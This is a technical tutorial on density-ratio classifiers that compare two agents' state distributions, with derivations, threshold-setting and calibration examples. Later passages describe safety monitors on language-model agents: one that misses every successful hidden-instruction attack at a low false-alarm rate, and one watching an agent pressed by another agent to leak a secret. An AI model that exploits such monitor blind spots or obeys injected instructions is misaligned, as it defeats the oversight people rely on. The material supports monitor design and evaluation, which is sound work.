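# Density-ratio classifiers for finding states that one policy visits and another rarely does

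## How a classifier learns which policy a state came from

A density-ratio classifier is a statistical model that estimates which of two sources produced a data point. When the sources are two agents (robots, game-playing programs, or anything else that acts step by step in an environment), the data points are the situations the agents get into. A short formula converts the classifier's output into the ratio of how often one agent gets into a given situation to how often the other does. Sorting situations by this ratio puts those typical of one agent and unusual for the other at the top.

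Most work on agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Developers there often have two versions of an agent, such as one from before further training and one from after, or one they trust and one they don't. They can tell from the average rewards which version does better, but not in which situations the two differ. The difference may be limited to a few situations that take up a few per cent of the agent's time.

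### States, policies and visiting frequencies

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one time step. For a delivery robot, it might include position and speed, and perhaps the image from the robot's camera. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action if the agent acts partly at random. A *rollout* is a record of what happens when a policy runs in its environment. The *target policy* is the one whose characteristic states we want to find, and the *reference policy* is the one we compare it with.

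Over many rollouts a policy spends some share of its time in each state. These shares add up to one and form the policy's *visitation distribution*, also known as its occupancy measure. The plainest version, which *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) uses, takes the probability of being in a state at each time step and averages it over the length of an episode. Theoretical work more often uses a discounted version. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, writes it as

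d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, and the factor 1 − γ in front makes the weights sum to one even if the run never ends. With γ = 0.99, the first step has a weight of 0.01, and the first 69 steps have half the total weight. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the result is still close to a count of actual visits, but weighted toward early ones.

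Recorded states used without reweighting follow the undiscounted state distribution. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) describes how to draw one state from the discounted distribution by picking a random run length from a geometric distribution with parameter 1 − γ, running the policy for that many steps, and keeping only the last state. Weighting each recorded state by γᵗ gives the same distribution without discarding the rest of the run. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019) reports that many practitioners do neither, and suggests that the motive is sample efficiency, since discounting gives late steps exponentially little weight. Leaving out the discount also helps when looking for unusual states. With γ = 0.99, all the steps from 500 onwards together carry less than 0.7% of the weight, so an agent that goes wrong only late in a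 run would be hard to detect. A classifier works with either distribution, provided that the same one is used for both policies.

### Why comparing actions is not enough

It takes less work to compare the actions two policies would choose in a fixed set of states, but this leaves out how those actions affect the environment. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) illustrate the problem in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* with a "doorway" in a small simulated world. Two policies act almost alike, but a single action decides whether the agent gets through to the other side, and one of the policies never does. A comparison of actions rates the two as very similar. The researchers add that in practice the doorway might be a real one, the critical moment in grasping an object, or one button press in a video game.

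Two policies that rarely disagree can still spend most of their time in different states. Suppose an agent starts at a doorway between two rooms and can't leave a room once it is inside. Policy A steps left, policy B steps right, and they act identically in every other state. With γ = 0.99, the doorway takes up 1% of each policy's discounted time, so on average the policies disagree about 1% of the time. Each policy spends the remaining 99% in a room that the other policy never enters. Achiam proved that the absolute differences between the two visitation distributions, over all states, add up to at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference in actions, where the difference at any one state runs from 0 to 1. Here the limit is 198 × 0.01 = 1.98, and the actual gap is 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, so a sensible environment can reach the bound exactly.

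Comparing actions can also overstate how much two policies differ. Kanervisto and colleagues describe an environment so random that actions hardly matter. Both policies effectively wander at random there, but their actions can still look very different. They also describe policies that differ only in states neither can reach. No rollout would show that difference, but it counts in full if those states are in the fixed set.

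Small differences between two policies' actions can add up to large differences in the states they visit, even if no single action sends them down separate paths. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. One policy tended to give only slightly less insulin than a trusted one, but its patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Comparing doses state by state cannot detect this effect, because each dose changes the state in which the agent chooses the next one.

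Comparing visited states requires running both policies. This takes a long time if the environment is slow, needs more data if it is highly random, and may be unwise in the physical world if one of the policies isn't trusted.

### The training procedure

The procedure is ordinary supervised learning on an unusual pair of classes. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) sets out the general recipe for any two samples, and for policies it comes to this:

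1. Run both policies in the same environment, from the same distribution of starting situations, and record the states.
2. Pool all the states. Label those from the target policy 1 and those from the reference policy 0.
3. Train a classifier to output a number D(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s, adjusting its parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss.
4. Feed in any state, including one that was not in the training data, and read off D(s). This is the state's *score*.

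The cross-entropy loss is −log D(s) for each state from the target policy and −log(1 − D(s)) for each state from the reference policy. When D(s) is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 if the state came from the target policy and about 2.30 if it came from the reference policy, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

This is also why the scores don't all go to 0 or 1. Suppose 125 recorded states look identical to the classifier, 100 from the target policy and 25 from the reference policy, so it has to give them all the same score. A score of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.693 per state, and 0.99 gives 0.929 because the loss on each of the 25 reference states is so large. The average loss is lowest, at 0.500, when the score is 0.8, which is the share of target states among the 125.

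The classifier can be a neural network or a simple logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of features and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The choice of what to include in the description of a state matters more, because the classifier can only find differences that the description contains. The description need not match the policy's input. Kanervisto and colleagues mention recording just the x and y coordinates of a robot in a maze. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) feeds its classifier numbers from inside the network that controls a robot arm, so it estimates a density ratio over those internal representations. An irrelevant field that reveals the policy, such as a timestamp when the two policies were recorded on different days, would let the classifier score well without learning anything about behaviour.

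Several groups train the classifier on state-action pairs, using the same mathematics. The ratio for a pair equals the ratio for the state multiplied by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of taking that action there. A pair can therefore score high even when both policies visit the state equally often, so training on states alone is cleaner for finding states.

A class can also combine several policies or group episodes by outcome. Kanervisto and colleagues trained one classifier per policy, using the pooled states of all the other policies as the reference, to avoid training one for every pair. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, put a robot's successful episodes in one class and its failed ones in the other. *Beyond IPS* (2026), on online advertising, uses more than two classes, training a single classifier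 to predict which of several ad-serving policies produced a given impression.

### From the score to the density ratio

Write p(s) for the target policy's visiting frequency at state s and q(s) for the reference policy's. With equally many states from each policy, the average loss at a single state s is proportional to

−p log D − q log(1 − D).

The classifier can choose D separately for each state if it is flexible enough, so it is enough to minimise this expression on its own. Park and colleagues spell out the steps. The derivative with respect to D is −p/D + q/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives qD = p(1 − D), and therefore

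D(s) = p(s) / (p(s) + q(s)).

The second derivative, p/D² + q/(1 − D)², is always positive, so this is the only minimum. Dividing D by 1 − D then cancels the shared denominator:

p(s)/q(s) = D(s) / (1 − D(s)).

The left-hand side is the *density ratio*, and the right-hand side is the odds. A score of 0.5 means that both policies visit the state equally often, and 0.75 means that the target policy visits it three times as often. Most neural networks compute the logarithm of these odds just before converting it to a score between 0 and 1, so getting the log of the density ratio takes no extra computation.

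Some authors prefer a bounded ratio. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) divides p by the average of p and q. If g is the ordinary ratio, the relative one is 2g/(g + 1), which never exceeds 2. This is twice the score D(s), so ranking states by either gives the same order.

Unequal samples need a correction. With N states from the target policy and M from the reference policy, the classifier's best score becomes Np/(Np + Mq), and the ratio is

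p(s)/q(s) = (M/N) × D(s) / (1 − D(s)).

*Density Ratio Estimation*, a review by Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, derives the same formula from Bayes' theorem. For example, suppose there are 1,000 target states and 4,000 reference states, and the target policy spends 10% of its time in a region where the reference policy spends 2.5%. Each policy contributes 100 states from that region, so the classifier's score there is 0.5. Without the correction, this score would imply that the two policies visit the region equally often. Multiplying the odds of 1 by 4,000/1,000 gives the correct ratio, 4. No correction is needed if training draws equal numbers of states from each class.

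A weight that depends only on the state multiplies both terms of the loss and cancels out. Park and colleagues use weights that also depend on how a state compares with the rest of its run. Because these weights may not cancel, Park and colleagues treat the scores of their final, weighted classifier as a ranking of candidate actions rather than as exact density ratios.

This describes the best possible classifier with unlimited data. A real classifier only approximates it, and the approximation can be poor where the two policies visit few of the same states.

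### Why not estimate the two frequencies separately?

Estimating p and q separately and then dividing is unreliable when q is small, because a small error in q can change the ratio greatly. Suppose the true values at some state are p = 0.05 and q = 0.005, a ratio of 10. If the estimate of p is 0.004 too high, the ratio becomes 10.8. If the estimate of q is 0.004 too low, the ratio becomes 50. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standing concern about methods that model the densities separately. The problem is worst at states that the reference policy rarely visits, which are the ones of interest here.

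Estimating the two densities separately also means learning details that the ratio doesn't need. If the state includes a camera image, models of p and q must each capture how often every pattern of light and wallpaper appears. Details that vary in the same way under both policies cancel in the ratio, so a classifier can ignore them from the start. *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing* (Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues, 2009) connects this with Vapnik's principle, which advises against estimating densities because doing so is often harder than the original task.

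Before density-ratio estimation was applied to agents, statisticians developed it largely for *covariate shift*, where a model's inputs in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) estimates the ratio directly to reweight the training examples. Estimating the ratio with a classifier is an older method, which the review by Sugiyama and colleagues traces to work by Qin in 1998.

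### An example with five regions

Suppose a delivery robot moves around a building with five regions, and its state is the region it is in. Its developers compare a newly trained target policy with an older reference policy, using the same number of states from each.

| Region | Target policy, p | Reference policy, q | Ratio p/q | Score D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lobby | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
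| Corridor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Office | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.67 | 0.625 |
| Storeroom | 0.10 | 0.025 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Server room | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.909 |

The target policy spends most of its time in the lobby, which has the lowest score. The server room has the highest score, though the target policy is there for only one step in twenty. A state can therefore be characteristic of the target policy without being common under it. Ranking states by how often the target policy visits them would have put the server room last.

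The scores also bunch up near 1 when the ratio is large. Raising the ratio from 4 to 10 raises the score from 0.80 to 0.909, and raising it from 10 to 100 adds only about 0.08 more. A tiny error in a score close to 1 therefore causes a large error in the estimated ratio.

The ratios in the table can also be checked by multiplying each one by the reference policy's share of time in that region and adding the results, which gives 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1. This sum is the ratio's mean under the reference distribution. It equals one for the true ratio if the reference policy visits every state the target policy visits, because q × p/q is p, and the values of p sum to one. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) scales the estimated ratio so that this mean is one. An estimate whose mean is far from one is wrong, but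 a mean of one doesn't prove that the estimate is right.

### A high ratio is not the same as a rare state

The reference policy is hardly ever in the server room, but the score in the last row of the table doesn't establish this. In another building, the target policy might spend 0.50 of its time in the server room and the reference policy 0.05. The ratio would still be 10 and the score 0.909, but in a rollout of 200 steps the reference policy would spend ten steps there on average, compared with one in the original building. Multiplying p and q by the same number leaves D unchanged, so even a perfectly accurate score can't distinguish the two cases.

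Whether this matters depends on what the developers want to know. If they want to tell which policy is running, the ratio is enough. If they want to find places the reference policy has visited so little that nobody has had much chance to see what goes wrong there, one visit in twenty steps is too many. "Rarely visits" then requires both that the ratio be at least some value k and that q(s) be at most some small value ε. With k = 5 and ε = 0.01, the server room in the original building passes and the one in the other building fails. The condition on q(s) isn't enough by itself, because it also admits places that neither policy ever enters, such as a broom cupboard.

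The ratio also puts a loose upper limit on how often the reference policy visits a region. For separate regions like these, p can't exceed 1, so q can't exceed 1 divided by the ratio. A ratio of 10 guarantees only that the reference policy spends at most a tenth of its time in the region. Guaranteeing at most 1% from the ratio alone requires a ratio of at least 100, which means a score of at least 0.990, where small errors in the score change the ratio most.

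It is usually better to measure q(s) directly. With five regions, we can do this by counting visits. Kanervisto and colleagues tried counting as a baseline for continuous states, dividing each dimension of the state into ten bins and recording the share of visits in each cell. Two dimensions give a manageable 100 cells, but eight give 100 million, nearly all of which would stay empty.

A second classifier can make the counting unnecessary. Graves, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning robust driving policies without online exploration*, had driving data from a mixture of human and automatic drivers and needed to know how likely those drivers had been to take each action. They trained a classifier to tell the recorded actions from actions drawn uniformly at random. The classifier's odds estimate the ratio of the two densities, and the uniform density is known exactly, so multiplying them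 gives the density of the recorded actions. The same method can be applied to states by training a classifier to tell the reference policy's states from points drawn uniformly from the state space, then multiplying its odds by the uniform density. On a floor of 100 square metres, the uniform density is 0.01 per square metre, so a score of 0.2 at some spot gives odds of 0.25 and a visiting density of 0.0025 per square metre. This should work for positions on a floor but probably not for camera images, because uniformly drawn pixels look like static, and a classifier could tell them from a photograph without learning much about q.

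Unlike a cut-off on the ratio p/q, a cut-off on q(s) depends on the units used to measure the state. In a continuous space the chance of being at one exact point is zero, so q(s) is a density, and measuring the floor in centimetres instead of metres divides every value of q by 10,000. It divides p by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. A cut-off on q(s) therefore only makes sense together with the size of the patch it refers to, such as less than 1% of the time within any one square metre.

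## Choosing a threshold: precision against coverage

A score only ranks states. To get a list of flagged states, we pick a *threshold* t and flag every state that scores t or more. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more of the target policy's states.

*Coverage*, often called recall, is the share of the target policy's states that score at least t. The *false-alarm rate* is the corresponding share for the reference policy. As formulas,

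C(t) = Σ p(s) and F(t) = Σ q(s),

where both sums run over the states with D(s) ≥ t. *Precision* is the share of flagged states that came from the target policy. It also depends on the *base rate* π, the fraction of all the examined states that come from the target policy:

precision = πC / (πC + (1 − π)F).

In the delivery robot's building, with equally many states from each policy, a threshold of 0.6 flags the office, the storeroom and the server room. Coverage is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35, the false-alarm rate is 0.12 + 0.025 + 0.005 = 0.15, and precision is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15) = 0.70. The table adds two higher thresholds and a last column for a much lower base rate.

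| Threshold | Flagged regions | Coverage | False-alarm rate | Precision, π = 0.5 | Precision, π = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | Office, storeroom, server room | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.023 |
| 0.75 | Storeroom, server room | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.048 |
| 0.9 | Server room | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.91 | 0.092 |

Precision is an average over all flagged states, and flags on states just above the threshold are right less often than that average. With a threshold of 0.6 and equal numbers, 70% of all flags are right, but only 62.5% of the flags in the office are. For anyone who acts on flags one at a time, each state's own score is therefore a better guide than the overall precision.

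### When target states are rare

Developers usually train the classifier on equal numbers of states from each policy, but the mix in use may be very different. Suppose the reference policy runs the robot and the target policy takes over for 1% of the steps. Coverage and the false-alarm rate stay the same, because neither depends on the mix, but at a threshold of 0.9, precision falls from 91% on the balanced data to about 9%. Out of 10,000 states, 100 come from the target policy, and the classifier flags five of them along with about 50 of the 9,900 reference states.

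The formula is easier to use with odds. *Agentic Security* (2026), which analyses automated tools for finding security holes, writes precision this way:

odds that a flag is right = π/(1 − π) × C/F.

At a base rate of 1% the first factor is 1/99, so C/F must reach 99 for half the flags to be right. In the building C/F is 2.3, 5 and 10 at the three thresholds. It can't go higher, because C/F is an average of the density ratio over the flagged states and no region has a ratio above 10. So no threshold gives precision above about 9% here.

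The scores themselves also need correcting if anyone wants to read them as probabilities. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general conversion from one base rate to another. For a classifier trained on equal numbers it reduces to

corrected score = πD / (πD + (1 − π)(1 − D)),

which turns the server room's 0.909 into 0.092. The conversion assumes that only the mix has changed and that each policy still visits states as often as before. It leaves the order of the states alone, so it can't improve the trade-off between coverage and false alarms.

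A second check on the flagged states can raise precision. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, the two values of C/F multiply, as *Agentic Security* shows. A second check with a C/F of 10 would raise the server room's precision from 9% to 50%. The coverages multiply too, so some target states are lost. But two checks built on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and a second check that only repeats the first one's mistakes adds nothing. Two classifiers trained on the same recorded states would probably have the same problem.

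### False alarms over a whole run

The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of a run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.005 per state, a reference run of 100 steps would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of at least one flag if the steps were independent.

The steps in a run aren't independent, because each state depends on the one before. A robot that is in the server room now will probably still be there at the next step, so flags come in clusters. At a flag rate of 0.005, a 100-step run has half a flagged step on average. If each visit to the server room lasts ten steps, there is one visit every 20 runs on average, and only about 5% of runs contain a flag.

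*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold however the flags within a run depend on each other. With n steps per run and a flag rate of F per step, the share of runs with at least one flag can be anywhere from F to nF, capped at 1. For the robot, the range is 0.5% to 50%. At the low end, one run in 200 takes place entirely in the server room, and at the high end no run has more than one flagged step. Measuring F more accurately on a larger set of single states doesn't narrow this range, so someone has to count flagged runs.

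### Why the best rule uses the ratio

Neyman and Pearson proved the result that justifies ranking states by the density ratio in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). In the terms used here, among all sets of states with a given false-alarm rate, the one with the greatest coverage consists of the states where p/q exceeds some constant k. D increases with p/q, so a threshold on the true score picks out the same sets.

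The proof is an exchange argument. Let A be the set where p/q exceeds k, and let B be any other set with the same false-alarm rate. If we remove the states that A and B share, the remainders have the same total q. Since p is more than k times q everywhere in A's remainder and at most k times q everywhere in B's, A's remainder has at least as much total p as B's. A therefore has at least as much coverage as B.

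Ranking states by the difference p − q instead of the ratio can give less coverage at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the developers in the building example can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 0.12. The office has the largest difference (0.08, against 0.075 for the storeroom and 0.045 for the server room), so ranking by difference flags it first. That uses the whole 0.12 and gives a coverage of 0.20. Ranking by ratio starts with the server room and the storeroom, which together use only 0.03. The remaining 0.09 is enough to flag a random three-quarters of the visits to the office, which brings coverage to 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.30.

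*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) explains this in economic terms. Adding a state to the flagged set increases coverage by p(s) and false alarms by q(s). The state is worth adding if p(s) exceeds k times q(s), so k acts as the price of false alarms, measured in coverage. A tighter limit on false alarms means a higher price.

The lemma applies to the true ratio, and its guarantee does not carry over to an estimated ratio whose errors change the order of the states. It also applies to only one target policy. Neyman and Pearson point out that the best region against one alternative need not be the best against another, so a classifier trained to find one policy's states may do poorly on a different policy. Finally, the lemma covers decisions about single states, and the previous calculation shows that the rates for whole runs can be very different.

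### Weighing the costs of the two errors

The lemma gives a family of rules, one for each k, without picking among them. One way to pick is to put a cost on each kind of error. Let a false alarm cost a and a missed target state cost m. Flagging state s risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − π)q(s)a. Leaving it unflagged risks a miss, at an expected cost of πp(s)m. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

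p(s)/q(s) ≥ k, with k = (1 − π)a / (πm),

and for a classifier trained on equal numbers this is the same as D(s) ≥ k/(1 + k).

Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is 1%. Then k is 99/50 = 1.98 and the threshold is 0.66, which flags the storeroom and the server room. Per 10,000 states, that rule misses 85 target states and raises 297 false alarms. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 50, the total loss is 85 × 50 + 297 = 4,547. Flagging the office as well raises the loss to 4,735, and dropping the storeroom instead raises it to about 4,800. If the two errors are equally bad, k is 99, the threshold is 0.99, and the rule with the lowest loss for this building is to flag nothing.

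If a flag stops the robot, the stop causes some loss even when the flag is right, which is easy to overlook when setting the threshold. If each stop has a loss of 1 and each target state where the robot isn't stopped has a loss of 3, a correct flag saves 2, so stopping is worthwhile once the corrected probability reaches 1/(1 + 2), or one third. Assigning no loss to correct flags would lower the threshold to 1/(1 + 3), or one quarter, and cause too many stops. Elkan found a mistake of this type in the cost table of a well-known credit dataset. The table gave refusing a loan a different cost depending on whether the customer would have repaid, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

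The bigger weakness is the dependence on π. If the costs stay as they were in the first example but the target policy takes over for 10% of the steps instead of 1%, k is 0.18 and the threshold is 0.15. Every score in the building is above that threshold, so the cost-minimising rule flags every state. *Learning Your Way to Maximum Power* (2010) makes the general point that a rule tuned to minimise cost can become arbitrarily bad when the mix of cases shifts. A rule that fixes the false-alarm rate and maximises coverage avoids this problem because neither quantity involves π, although its precision still changes with the base rate.

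### Setting the threshold in practice

Fixing the false-alarm rate requires only reference runs that were not used to train the classifier. The obvious method is to score the states in those runs and choose the threshold that 5% of the scores exceed. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this 1,000 times, choosing each threshold from a separate sample. The true false-alarm rate exceeded 5% about half the time, as expected, because a threshold chosen this way is as likely to be too low as too high.

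Their remedy is to leave a margin. Sort n held-out scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold (k here is a position in the list). The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α is then at most

Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, for j = k, …, n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Take the smallest k for which this is at most δ, the risk one is willing to run. With 1,000 scores, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the rule lets 38 scores exceed the threshold instead of 50. Below a certain sample size even the highest score isn't safe enough. The minimum is log δ / log(1 − α), which is 59 scores for a 5% limit and 598 for a limit of 0.5%.

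The method assumes independent scores, but the scores of successive states in a run are not independent. Treating each run as one data point avoids this problem. Robotics groups do this when setting alarms for robot failures, though their scores measure signs of failure, not which policy is running. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest score in each calibration run and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of these maxima. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and targets false alarms in 5% of runs, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. A new run of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding that threshold, averaged over all possible sets of 19 runs. The chance of drawing a set whose threshold gives a true false-alarm rate above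 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires the 59 runs of the stricter rule.

This also assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which lets the threshold vary during a run, calibrates on familiar tasks and notes that its guarantee is only approximate on new ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear and sensor drift among the reasons a threshold may become outdated.

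Gao found a large gap of this kind in a monitor that used a language-model agent's internal activations to predict whether the agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20% on the test cases. At a threshold meant to give 5%, one version of the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the attack worked, even though its AUROC was 0.922. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee any detections at a low false-alarm rate. For example, if 6% of negative cases score above every positive case and the other 94% score below every positive case, AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold with at most 5% false alarms misses all the positive cases.

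Developers can set a required precision, the share of flags that must be right, and use the lowest threshold that achieves it. In the building, a threshold of 0.9 gives 90% precision only if the target policy accounts for at least 47% of the states. Below that share, no threshold reaches 90%. This method is appealing because precision is easy to monitor once the system is in use, since someone can check a sample of the flags. Coverage is much harder to monitor because nobody looks at the unflagged states.

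One way to choose a threshold is to fix the number of flags. If reviewers can check 100 states a day, the classifier flags the 100 with the highest scores. With 10,000 states a day and a 1% base rate, the server room yields about 55 flags, and the other 45 can go to a random sample of storeroom states. A fixed budget keeps the workload predictable and needs no estimate of π, but it still produces 100 flags on a day when nothing is wrong. If the target policy runs for half the day, the server room alone produces 275 candidates, almost all of them genuine, and the budget covers only 100 of them.

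*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) instead uses two thresholds to control how much compute it uses. A small classifier scores the internal activations of Google's language model. When a score falls between the thresholds, a language model that needs more compute gives a second opinion. Moving the thresholds further apart makes this happen more often.

### When to favour coverage and when to favour precision

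Neyman and Pearson recall Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict. They write that whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals, and they leave the investigator to decide how to balance the two errors.

When a person reviews a safety monitor's flags, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a miss may do serious harm. This favors a low threshold and high coverage, as long as reviewers can keep up. Wrongly halting an agent, changing what it does or accusing its owner is much worse than wasting a reviewer's time, so these interventions need high precision.

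*FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) tests whether one game-playing policy is a stolen copy of another by comparing their actions rather than the states they visit. It adds specially designed noise to the suspect's observations and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes as the original. Each noise pattern counts as a vote for "stolen" if the two policies' actions match at least half the time, and the test labels the suspect stolen only if it gets a majority of up to ten votes. One or two patterns occasionally matched an unrelated policy, but the majority vote never labeled one stolen. The test missed some copies. After further training to make it robust to such noise, a stolen Pong policy received no votes out of ten and played as well as before.

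The same monitor can need different thresholds depending on what happens after an alarm. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, had one language-model agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. A classifier on the second agent's activations tried to predict, before each output, whether that output would leak the secret. At a threshold that flagged 5% of outputs in harmless episodes, it caught 82% of the leaking outputs. That threshold may be suitable for queuing outputs for review, but halting the agent at any alarm would also have stopped most of the harmless episodes. Even if false alarms were independent, a 5% rate per output would stop 64% of harmless 20-round episodes. Adding a second check on the text didn't solve this problem.

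Whether a classifier is used for monitoring or intervention is only a rough guide to how much harm each kind of error does. An emergency stop for a robot arm next to a person is an intervention, but it should favour coverage because an unnecessary stop does much less harm than an injury.

### Early warnings for a robot model

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows that a classifier can rank steps well without providing a usable alarm. OpenVLA is an open model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Mahato and Ren ran it 20 times on each of five simulated tasks, then repeated the runs with a black rectangle covering part of the image. Successes fell from 57 in 100 runs to 17. They trained a logistic regression on the model's internal activations to distinguish steps shortly before a failure from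 earlier steps. The classifier therefore compares times within a run rather than two policies, but the threshold problem is the same.

On failed runs with the rectangle, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly got 0.496, no better than guessing.

Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clear-image runs. A warning began after two consecutive scores above the threshold, lasted three steps, and was followed by a five-step pause. The classifier still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per clear-image run, and warnings were active for 2.63% of the steps. Those figures imply runs of roughly 380 steps. If high scores were independent, two in a row would occur less than once per run on average (0.05² × 380 ≈ 0.95), so they evidently cluster, and requiring two in a row gives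 less protection against false warnings than it seems to. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA also failed in 43 of the 100 original clear-image runs. But Mahato and Ren counted warnings on the same runs they used to set the threshold, so the count isn't an estimate for new runs.

They also report an AUPRC of 0.352. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against coverage, or roughly the average precision across all levels of coverage. Mahato and Ren caution that random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, the share of steps that come shortly before a failure, rather than 0.5. A much weaker classifier in the same study, with an AUROC of 0.585, had an AUPRC of 0.035, which suggests a prevalence of a few per cent at most. An AUPRC of 0.352 is a large improvement on that baseline, but most warnings would still be wrong at many thresholds. AUPRCs can't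 be compared directly between datasets in which failures are not equally common.

Mahato and Ren also caution against splitting a run between training and test data. Neighbouring steps of a run are nearly identical, so a classifier can do well by recognising the run. Confidence intervals should likewise come from resampling whole runs. Keeping runs whole wouldn't have been enough in this study, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so a test run could closely repeat a training run. Mahato and Ren conclude that a proper test must also hold out starting positions or seeds. They say their results show that the two kinds of step can be separated after the fact, not that failures can be predicted in new runs. A classifier that compares two policies needs the same precaution if both policies always start from the same few places.

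## When the estimated ratio is wrong

The formulas so far describe the best possible score. A trained classifier can label nearly every state correctly and still give a ratio that is off by many orders of magnitude, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the ratio is right.

### Policies that barely overlap

Suppose the state is a robot's position along a line. Under the reference policy, positions follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the target policy, they follow one with mean 10 and the same variance. The true log density ratio at position x is

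log p(x)/q(x) = 10x − 50,

which is zero at the midpoint, x = 5. The midpoint is five standard deviations from both means. If we record 10,000 states from each policy, there is a 99.4% chance that every target state lies above 5 and every reference state below it.

Every classifier with log-odds a(x − 5) and a positive slope a separates the two samples perfectly. At position 10, which is typical of the target policy, the implied ratio is about 22,000 for a slope of 2, about 5 × 10²¹ for the true slope of 10, and about 3 × 10⁴³ for a slope of 20. The training loss is already about 0.0003 at a slope of 2, and it keeps falling as the slope rises past 10 without limit, so minimizing it doesn't recover the true slope. The learned slope depends instead on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights. More data would barely help, since even a million states from each policy would include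 fewer than one on the wrong side of 5 on average.

With a single coordinate, all these classifiers at least rank the states correctly. They may not if we add a second coordinate, y, with mean 0 and variance 1 under both policies. The true ratio doesn't depend on y, but a classifier that uses x + 0.5y in place of x still separates the samples about 92% of the time. It ranks (9.5, 2) above (10, 0), even though the true ratio is about 150 times higher at (10, 0).

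Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the target's states, in units called nats. In their experiments, classifiers usually estimated the ratio poorly once the gap exceeded about 20 nats. The two Gaussians above are 50 nats apart. In one experiment, the model had a single adjustable parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly, but 10,000 samples still gave an estimate far from the truth. Each tenfold increase in sample size reduced the error by only a roughly constant amount.

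A simple measure of overlap is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of p(s) and q(s). In the delivery robot's building it is 0.80, and the best possible accuracy on balanced data is one minus half of that, or 60%. For the two Gaussians the overlap is less than one in a million. Accuracy near 100% on held-out data is therefore a sign that the estimated ratio may be wrong, even though the classifier is good at identifying which policy is running.

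Poor overlap also invalidates the check that the ratio's mean under the reference policy is one. That mean depends almost entirely on reference states near position 10, which no realistic sample contains. With 10,000 reference states, the sample mean of even the true ratio would typically be about a billionth.

### Bridging the gap

Telescoping estimation replaces one easy classification task with several harder ones. Rhodes and colleagues' method writes the ratio as a product,

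p/q = p/p₁ × p₁/p₂ × … × pₘ₋₁/q,

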